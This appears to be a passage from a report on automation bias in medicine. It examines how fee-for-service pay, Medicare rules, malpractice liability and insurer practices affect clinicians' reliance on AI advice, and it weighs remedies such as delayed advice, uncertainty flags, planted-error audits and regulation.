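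If an employer pays a single bonus for reaching an annual RVU target, the financial incentive to read quickly changes during the year. A radiologist who is just short of the target in December could lose the whole bonus by reading slowly, while one who has already reached it will get the bonus either way. Researchers could study how this incentive affects reliance on AI by comparing how often the same radiologists accept wrong AI output shortly before and shortly after they reach the target. They would also need scans read without AI in both periods as a baseline.

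Payment per service may also encourage some errors more than others. If a radiologist accepts a false AI mark, the patient may be sent for another scan, which brings the practice another fee. Searching an unmarked scan for something the AI missed takes time and usually finds nothing. The incentive therefore favours commission errors that lead to more tests and omission errors that come from stopping the search early. This is an inference from how the fees work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

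### Medicare's fees in 2026 and 2027

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets the RVUs that many private insurers and employers also use. As CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains, each service has separate RVUs for the clinician's work, the costs of running a practice and malpractice insurance. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adjusts them for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

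fee = (work RVUs + practice RVUs + malpractice RVUs) × conversion factor

Medicare's conversion factor for most physicians was $33.40 in 2026, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule*. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* reports that the final rule for 2027, issued on November 4, 2026, lowers payment rates for most physicians by 2.31%, mainly because a temporary 2.5% increase from Congress expires. That implies a conversion factor of about $32.63.

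The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* lists a proposed value of 1.00 work RVU for a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye. At that value, Medicare would pay about $33 for the radiologist's work before local adjustments, whether reading the scan took three minutes or ten.

In 2026, CMS also introduced an "efficiency adjustment", which cut work RVUs by 2.5% for services not priced by time, including radiology, procedures and diagnostic tests. CMS argued that clinicians get faster at these services but the RVUs don't reflect it. New services and those on Medicare's telehealth list are exempt. *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the American Medical Association counted more than 7,000 affected services.

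The adjustment will recur every three years, so CMS did not propose another general cut for 2027. CMS estimated that its 2026 changes together would lower radiology payments by 2%, excluding the change in the conversion factor. AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026* reports a 3% fall in radiologists' professional fees in hospitals and a 1% rise for imaging centres.

A single adjustment only slightly reduces the time available for checking. A radiologist who reads 100 scans in 400 minutes would need to read about 102.6 in the same time to earn the same number of work RVUs, which leaves 6 seconds less for each. If CMS made the same cut four times, in 2026, 2029, 2032 and 2035, the radiologist would need to read about 111 scans and have 23 seconds less for each. Future cuts may be larger or smaller, because CMS ties them to a measure of productivity.

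If AI makes reading faster, the lower RVUs could keep pay in line with the time required. But if radiologists need some of the time saved to check the AI, the cuts would make those checks harder to afford. CMS has said that technology may affect some services differently from others and that it welcomes data on this.

Lower fees could lead doctors to spend either more or less time checking each case. When fees fall, a doctor loses less income for each minute spent checking, which is a reason to check more. But a doctor who wants to keep the same income has to see more cases. Studies of Medicare fees have found evidence of both incentives. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) found that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. *Physician response to Medicare fee reductions* (Yip, 1998) found that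 heart surgeons who lost the most income to fee cuts did more bypass operations, recovering about 70% of the loss. Neither study measured the time doctors spent on each patient or their use of decision aids.

When CMS announced the 2027 rule, its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said that fee-for-service payment has "rewarded volume over value". The rule expands payment for prevention and coordinated care, but a radiologist paid per scan still has the same reason to read quickly.

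### Volume pay and the quality of care

Paying clinicians by volume can improve some parts of care. In *Physician reimbursement by salary or fee-for-service*, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin (1987) randomly assigned trainee paediatricians to earn either a fee per visit or a salary. Those paid per visit saw their patients more often, mostly for routine check-ups. They missed fewer recommended visits but also provided more visits than the guidelines called for.

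Few randomised studies have tested how payment methods affect doctors' behaviour. *Capitation, salary, fee-for-service and mixed systems of payment* (Gosden, Forland and colleagues, 2000), a review, found only four studies rigorous enough to include, and those provided little evidence about patients' health. In a laboratory experiment, *How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour* (2011), Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen asked medical students to choose how many services to give imaginary patients. The students provided about a third more services when they earned a fee for each one than when they earned a fixed sum per patient.

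Each of these studies mainly measured how many services doctors provided, whereas automation bias depends on how carefully they perform each one. A radiologist is paid for each scan read, and a careless reading counts the same as a careful one.

The time a doctor spends on a colonoscopy may affect what they find. *Colonoscopic Withdrawal Times and Adenoma Detection during Screening Colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) compared 12 doctors in a private practice. Those who took at least six minutes on average to withdraw the camera found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. Doctors are not normally paid more for a longer examination. However, the slower doctors may also have been more skilled, and the study did not vary pay, so it cannot show that payment made anyone hurry.

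Radiologists' higher error rates on busy shifts, described earlier, also do not show whether pay for volume affects automation bias, because radiologists can have long lists whether or not they are paid by volume. A hospital that switched from RVU-based pay to salaries could provide better evidence if its caseload stayed the same. Researchers could compare errors before and after the switch in cases with correct AI advice, wrong AI advice and no AI.

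### Accountability and rewards in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments suggest that people check automated aids more carefully when they have to answer for their own accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a flight-simulator task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the other students.

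The effect depended on what people were accountable for. Students held accountable for other parts of the task did not get the same protection. If an employer tells clinicians that accuracy matters but reviews only their RVUs each month, the clinicians are in effect accountable for speed.

In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful in general, so the result does not show that a manager could produce the same effect by encouraging a sense of responsibility. Professionals may also already feel accountable, in which case an instruction would have less effect.

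In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), a review of research on human judgment, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under certain conditions. It works best when people know they will have to explain their reasoning before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what the audience wants to hear. People who do know tend to give the answer the audience prefers. A department that asks radiologists to justify every disagreement with the AI, but never an agreement, could therefore lead them to agree more often without checking its output more carefully.

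In the most relevant experiment on rewards, larger bonuses for correct answers also made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. The experiment was one of five in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), in which a total of 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In the other four, the difficulty of the mazes and explanations affected how often people followed wrong advice, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

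Anyone can check the answer to a maze by tracing the path, and the participants quickly learned whether checking was worth the trouble, whereas a radiologist may never learn whether a suspicious shadow was cancer. An employer can't pay for accuracy on a case until someone establishes the right answer, which may take years. The experiment also didn't compare rewards for correct answers with payment per maze, so it shows that rewarding accuracy can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but not that paying for speed increases it.

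An experiment could test the effect of paying for speed fairly cheaply. Prescribers could work through simulated cases for either a fixed fee or a fee per case, with and without an aid that is sometimes wrong.

### Medicare's extra payment for computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began to pay extra for its use in the early 2000s. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) found that its use in a sample of Medicare patients rose from 3.6% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost of computer-aided detection in the United States at more than $400 million a year.

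Computer-aided detection software spread before there was good evidence that it helped in ordinary practice. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton, Taplin and colleagues studied 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software. The table shows results at those seven before and after adoption.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
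| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the fall in specificity was. With lower specificity, readers recalled about 30 more women without cancer for every 1,000 they screened, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. These extra recalls could be commission errors, in which readers followed false marks. But the study did not record which marks readers saw or how they responded, and some facilities had only recently started using the software.

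Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from a later period, 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost identical, and readers found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The earlier study's extra false alarms had therefore disappeared, perhaps because the software had improved or readers had learned to ignore its false marks.

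In one part of the later study, radiologists may have relied too much on the software. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times as high with it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers alone would catch about 78% with the software, although the interval runs from 66% to almost 87%. They may have missed cancers that the software did not mark, like the most skilled readers in Povyakalo and colleagues' reanalysis. However, the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so those read with the software may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

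The history is good evidence that payment can help a decision aid spread without improving care. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because Medicare paid for use of the software whether the radiologist followed its marks, ignored them or searched the whole image again. Marketing and fear of lawsuits over missed cancers may also have encouraged adoption. In 2017, Medicare stopped paying separately for the software and included it in the ordinary mammography payment.

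Medicare is deciding how to pay for newer AI. It had no comprehensive policy for such software in hospital outpatient departments for 2026, according to the *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule Preliminary Summary*. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to label 36 billing codes "Software as a Medical Service" and keep payments roughly stable while CMS develops a long-term method. CMS finds AI hard to price because its payment systems are based on staff time, equipment and supplies, while running an algorithm again costs very little.

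Under the proposal, many of these services would keep their current payment categories instead of moving to rates based on recent claims, according to the American College of Radiology's *CY2027 HOPPS Proposed Rule ACR Initial Summary*. Stable rates help hospitals plan, but could also keep payment well above the cost of running the software. A hospital would then have a reason to use AI on as many patients as possible, as happened with mammography. The payment would affect how much clinicians rely on the AI only indirectly, for example if the hospital also raised clinicians' targets because it expected the AI to save time.

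CMS applies a stricter test to some inpatient payments, requiring technologies to show substantial clinical improvement to qualify for a temporary add-on payment, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. For fiscal year 2027, one AI tool that prioritises urgent CT scans qualifies for up to $137.53 per inpatient case. Evidence of benefit would have been useful before computer-aided detection spread, but a tool that passes such a test can still lead hurried radiologists to look less carefully at the scans it does not flag.

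### Blame for overruling an AI

In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI system had correctly flagged. About 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them first without AI and then again with it. If the two groups of jurors were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

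The radiologist made the same error in both versions, so jurors seem to have treated the independent first reading as a sign of care. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that two readings take longer but reduce legal risk. If the extra reading took one minute, the radiologist in the earlier example would give up $250 per 100 scans. A study of jurors cannot show whether the extra reading also makes diagnoses more accurate.

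An earlier experiment shows why a radiologist might instead protect themselves by agreeing with the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had no AI and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

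Given these results, dismissing an AI's mark is risky for a radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits. Accepting a false mark usually leads to another test, which can harm the patient but is less likely to end in a malpractice suit than a missed bleed. Liability therefore seems likely to increase commission errors.

Liability should have less effect on omission errors. When the AI flagged nothing, jurors judged a miss about as harshly as they would have without AI. Radiologists therefore had roughly the same legal reason to search the scan as they would without AI, but no extra legal reason to make up for the AI's weaknesses. A radiologist who finds something the AI missed also runs little legal risk by reporting it.

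*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) reports a similar finding for treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the physician.

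All these participants judged short written cases alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and must reach a verdict together. Most malpractice claims also end before a trial. But radiologists' fear of liability depends on what they expect jurors to do, so even an inaccurate belief about juries could change how they respond to AI. No study described here measured that response.

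Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may reduce the pressure on radiologists to agree with it. Bernstein told AJMC that people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. If jurors learn that 70% of a system's alarms are false, close to the rate in the earlier head-scan example, they can understand why a radiologist dismissed one. Otherwise, they may assume the system is nearly always right and blame the radiologist for ignoring a warning. Unlike another reading, this protection takes none of the radiologist's time, but it is available only after a lawsuit has begun.

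### Insurance reviewers and bulk denials

Physicians who review claims for health insurers also make many decisions a day with automated help, and their employers save money when they deny a claim. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described a system called PxDx, which checked whether Cigna considered the test or treatment on a claim acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. When it did not, company doctors could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

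According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost services. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care, so they did not prevent anyone from getting treatment, although patients could still face a bill.

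A doctor can't check a claim against the patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so these sign-offs involved almost no verification. They fit the definition of automation bias, but the usual explanations, such as misplaced trust or a lapse of attention, may not apply. Cigna had designed the process so that doctors did not need to open the files. The reporting does not establish how many denials were wrong, so it can't be used to measure the harm.

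naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed care after hospital stays, directly pressured employees to agree with an algorithm. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need in a nursing home. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, STAT, 2023) reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, then tightened the target to 1%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

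Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, for a total of 340 days. If the target is to keep the total within 1% of the prediction, the case manager has 3.4 days to spare. One patient who needs an extra week will cause them to miss the target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted. Checking the algorithm's predictions is therefore of little use to the case manager, who has almost no room to act on what they find.

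UnitedHealth said that naviHealth used the nH Predict algorithm as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage. It said that physician medical directors made decisions to deny coverage, based on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. But a physician who relies on a file prepared by a case manager may see mainly evidence that supports the predicted discharge date.

Employees may also have followed the algorithm to comply with a manager, even though they believed it was wrong. Teaching case managers about the algorithm's weaknesses could help those who trust it too much, but not those who already know its weaknesses and follow it because they fear losing their jobs.

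The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from a lawsuit by patients' families against UnitedHealth. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, reversed denials were about 0.18% of the total, and the error rate among the 99.8% that were not appealed is unknown. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the true rate is likely to be below 90%, but it could still be high.

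In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its review process during those years. The rise could reflect the automation, stricter policies or a change in the requests it received. Denial rates alone cannot show whether reviewers became less likely to question a recommendation.

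Both companies were sued over their practices. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed the families to pursue claims that it had broken its contracts, under which clinical staff or physicians were to make coverage decisions. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a case against Cigna proceed. Neither judge ruled on whether the company had wrongly denied care.

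Regulators have since required more human involvement. A Medicare rule that was in preparation before the news reports and took effect in 2024 requires private Medicare plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Under CMS guidance issued that February, plans may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but must still follow this rule. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026.

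Cigna's doctors already signed the denials, so requiring a human decision does not guarantee a careful one. Arizona's requirement for individual review comes closer to addressing the problem, but a reviewer with a high daily quota could still open each file for a few seconds and agree with the system. Regulators could learn more by measuring how long reviewers spend on each file, how often they overrule the system, and how many denials an independent physician would reverse in a random sample that includes patients who never appealed.

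Payment may still have the opposite effect. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for certain services. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care they judge inappropriate. CMS requires licensed clinicians to make any decision to deny payment, but those clinicians work for companies that earn more when spending falls. To test directly whether the method of payment changes how often reviewers accept wrong advice, researchers could give these clinicians and reviewers on fixed contracts the same requests and AI recommendations, then compare their decisions.

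## Ways to protect decisions under pressure

Most remedies for automation bias take time, which busy clinicians don't have. For a radiologist with 80 scans to read in four hours, a remedy that adds 30 seconds per scan takes up 40 minutes of the session. A useful remedy has to reduce the errors clinicians make when automated advice is wrong, and still work on a busy day. Most of the trials described here tested only whether the remedy reduced those errors.

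### Showing the advice second

Clinicians who read a case before seeing the AI's output make their first search without its influence, but seeing the output afterwards can still lead them to change a correct answer. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested both orders, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a scale like BI-RADS without telling the radiologists.

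Readers followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180) when they saw it before making their own reading, and changed to it in 33.9% (61 of 180) when they saw it afterwards. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of early advice to 12 in favour of late advice. Late advice may reduce these errors a little, but it clearly did not prevent most of them.

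In Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment, hurried people followed poor advice less often when it came late, but they took about a third longer per alien. A radiologist who normally spends about three minutes on a scan and slowed down by the same proportion would need about 80 more minutes to finish 80 scans.

A less resource-intensive method is to use the AI's result only when it disagrees with the clinician. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a breast screening programme in which two people read each mammogram as usual. If neither wanted to recall the woman but the AI flagged her, an arbitrator reviewed the case. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with few extra recalls. The programme measured cancer detection, so it does not show how often the arbitrators followed false flags.

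The same review describes software that would compare a radiologist's finished report with the AI's findings and raise an alert only if they differed. If they differed on 5% of 80 scans and each alert took a minute to resolve, the alerts would take four minutes in total. The absence of an alert could not lead the radiologist to stop searching a scan early, because the search would already be finished. After some months, though, the radiologist might search less carefully, expecting an alert to catch anything missed.

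### Forcing a first answer

Software can hide its advice until the clinician records an answer. At five seconds per answer, recording answers for 80 scans would take just under seven minutes. But a hurried reader can get around this by entering "normal" without looking at the scan. In screening, that answer would be right for more than 99% of women, so the recorded answers would look highly accurate.

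Even when clinicians give an honest first answer before seeing the AI output, they may not re-examine the case afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Counting changed answers would miss cases where the AI wrongly reassures a trainee, because the trainee's answer stays the same.

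A department could instead require clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the automated advice in a random tenth of cases. For a clinician who sees 80 patients a day, the eight prompts would take 40 seconds. They would do little to protect the other 72 patients, but they would show how accurate clinicians are without advice at different hours, and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the advice. This would provide much of the data on unaided performance that most studies of pressure lack.

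### Heatmaps and explanations

In the last phase of Pesapane and colleagues' study, readers also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's rating. They followed 17.8% of the wrong ratings they saw first, down from 36.1%. Among the two least experienced readers, who had 60 decisions between them, the rate fell from 41.7% (25 wrong decisions) to 20.0% (12).

A heatmap could suit a hurried reader, who can see at a glance that the AI has reacted to healthy tissue. At three seconds each, checking the heatmaps for 80 scans would take four minutes. However, the study did not vary time pressure, and the researchers suggest that it may be one reason readers still followed some wrong ratings.

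The heatmaps probably did less to stop readers from following wrong advice than the raw figures suggest. Every reader worked first without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. By the third round, they had seen the same mammograms twice and may have learned that the AI's ratings could be slightly off. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without, which would lower a rate of 36.1% only to about 24%.

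The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. If they changed the rating but left the heatmap unchanged, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other. When a real AI system mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap will probably highlight the same shadow and make the mistake more convincing.

Other evidence is less encouraging about AI explanations. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. It also cites a study of chest X-rays in which some heatmap methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 out of 1 for highlighting the diseased area.

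Written explanations may affect experts and beginners differently. In research described by Columbia DBMI, experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while others can take it as further evidence for the advice. In the heatmap study, by contrast, beginners gained most. Reading a 100-word explanation for each of 80 scans would also take 32 minutes at 250 words a minute, so busy clinicians would probably skip most of the explanations.

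### Flags for uncertain output

An AI system can also indicate which of its results are doubtful. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, which Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at a radiology conference. It sorts mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group for which radiologists should rely on their own judgment. Readers' average sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

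These gains are large, but the test included a far higher share of women with cancer than ordinary screening does. Only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared without AI were free of cancer, which implies that roughly half of the women in the test had it. The results also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how much of the gain came from less automation bias. Bahl said larger studies and tests in varied screening populations were still needed.

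Having an AI mark the cases it is uncertain about helps busy clinicians decide where to spend their time. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans and marks 200 scans as uncertain, including 14 of the 20 it got wrong. Suppose also that clinicians take a minute to check each scan and catch 80% of the mistakes in the scans they check.

| | Check every scan | Check uncertain scans only |
|---|---|---|
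| Time per 1,000 scans | 1,000 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Mistakes caught | 16 | about 11 |
| Time per mistake caught | 63 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Time for a list of 80 | 80 minutes | 16 minutes |

The weakness is that nobody now checks the six cases where the AI is confident but wrong. That number could rise sharply if a new scanner or a different group of patients makes the AI less accurate without lowering its confidence.

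A department can also change how readily the AI marks a finding. Taib and colleagues recommend this because of the harm that unmarked cancers did in their study. A more sensitive setting leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks. If it added four false marks to a list of 80 and each took two minutes to dismiss, the list would take eight minutes longer to read.

### Training and feedback

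Training does not take up time during a busy clinic. A 20-hour course like the one in the Pakistani trial averages about five and a half minutes per working day over a year. But that course did not stop doctors from following flawed advice.

Clinicians might instead learn from experience which advice to doubt. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. For each of 60 imaginary patients, physicians decided whether to give an invented drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect, if any, was the same in both groups.

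| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with drug / without | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effect, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effect, "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effect | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made the labels look correct. On average, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 14 of the others, because more of them got the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physician did, yet the physicians believed that the drug worked and that it worked better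 for the "highly sensitive" group.

The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Had they seen patients' histories, they might have doubted labels that conflicted with them. Vinas and colleagues did not vary time pressure either. Still, if physicians fail to learn from 60 immediate outcomes, they are unlikely to learn much from outcomes that arrive months later, mixed in with other work.

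Feedback should therefore identify the AI's mistakes explicitly. Pesapane and colleagues recommend teaching sessions about cases where readers and AI disagreed. A weekly ten-minute session would average two minutes per working day. These sessions might work better than a general warning, because discovering a failure affected people strongly in Manzey and colleagues' simulator. The sessions should also show where the AI fails most, such as in patients who have had chest surgery, because clinicians may otherwise come to distrust its correct advice as well.

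### Shorter lists, breaks and time to check

Employers can also reduce the pressure itself, but this is expensive. At the error rates Ivanovic and colleagues found, dividing one radiologist's 80 daily scans among three would prevent one known error about every 11 days. That would take two more radiologist shifts a day, or about 22 per error prevented, although the extra radiologists could also do other work. This estimate holds only if scan volume caused the whole difference in error rates. A cap on the number of scans also counts simple and complicated scans equally, and patients above the cap may have to wait.

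Three ten-minute breaks in an eight-hour shift take as long as reading ten scans. The evidence that they would improve accuracy is weak, since the Swedish nurses' decisions were nearly the same just before and just after a break. If the department adds breaks without shortening the list, a radiologist with 160 scans has 11 seconds less for each one.

Protected checking time would address automation bias more directly. Cutting a four-hour session from 80 scans to 75 would let a radiologist spend three minutes on each scan and have 15 minutes left for one-minute checks on the 20% that the AI marks as uncertain. Under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, the radiologist would no longer weigh each check against the next patient, because the schedule already includes time for it. Checks on images could come at the end of the session, but checks on AI-drafted notes should come straight after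 each visit, before the doctor forgets the conversation.

### Planted errors and audits

A department can test whether pressure affects its own staff by attaching wrong AI output to old scans with a known diagnosis and mixing them into the day's list. The software reveals the test as soon as the radiologist signs the report, so the false result never reaches a patient's record.

Suppose a department wants to know whether radiologists miss 20% of planted errors in quiet hours and 30% in busy ones. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each period is roughly

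n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. With 0.2 and 0.3, this gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. The table also shows smaller and larger rises, and how long the test would take if ten radiologists each saw one planted error a day.

| Miss rate, quiet → busy | Planted errors per period | Total | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 25% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 218 |
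| 20% → 30% | 290 | 580 | 58 |
| 20% → 40% | 80 | 160 | 16 |

At three minutes per scan, the test in the middle row would take 29 hours of reading, or about three hours per radiologist over nearly three months. The department should assign scans to quiet and busy hours at random, so that the harder ones don't all fall in one period, and every radiologist should read some scans in both. A smaller test would be too imprecise to be of much use, because with 50 planted errors per period, an observed rise of 10 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 27.

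To measure amplification, the department would also have to show radiologists comparable scans without AI output in both periods. If they missed 10% of those in quiet hours and 15% in busy ones, the amplification would be 5 points, and detecting it would take about 1,850 scans in each of the four conditions.

Planting errors in the AI's output might also help. If the AI is normally wrong on 2% of the 80 scans a radiologist reads in a day, one planted error a day raises the error rate the radiologist sees to about 3.2%, and each planted error brings immediate feedback. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, people noticed more failures when the system's reliability varied. But too many planted errors could teach radiologists to reject correct advice.

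Auditing how often clinicians agree with the AI takes none of their time, because the software already records it. But agreement changes little even when clinicians miss many more of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans and radiologists go from catching 80% of its mistakes to catching 50%, agreement rises only from 98.4% to 99.0%. Detecting that change would take about 5,600 scans per period, which ten radiologists could read in 14 days in all. Agreement could also rise because busy hours bring easier cases. A department can therefore use an audit by hour and workload to choose when to test radiologists with planted AI errors, but not to determine whether they have become careless.

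Pay could support these measures. The radiologist in the earlier example earns $10 per four-minute scan, so paying for a one-minute check on 20 of every 100 scans would cost $50, or 5% of the fees. It would be safer to pay for the scheduled time than for ticking a box, because radiologists could tick the box without doing the check. Luck would decide many bonuses for catching planted errors, even though the right answer is known at once. A radiologist who misses 20% in the long run could easily miss anywhere from 10% to 30% of 58 planted errors.

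### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress set four criteria for the exemption and that the FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. Other software must let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

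The guidance's definition of automation bias covers both commission and omission errors. Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its output. For example, software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a regulated device, while software that predicts longer-term risk from the same information can go unregulated. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the earlier wording that excluded time-critical software under a different criterion.

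The FDA states without qualification that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, citing one conference paper from 2004. Results from later experiments are less consistent. In one, pathologists working under a countdown gave the AI's advice more weight but did not abandon correct answers more often.

In its guidance, the FDA also judges urgency by the type of decision rather than the clinician's workload. A GP with 15 seconds for a routine drug alert may have less time to review it than a hospital doctor has for an emergency. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the intended user has enough time. The guidance is not binding. Software that fails the exemption criteria can still reach clinicians, but as a device under FDA oversight.

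*Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The article's requirement that two people separately verify a result applies only to certain biometric identification systems, not to medical AI.

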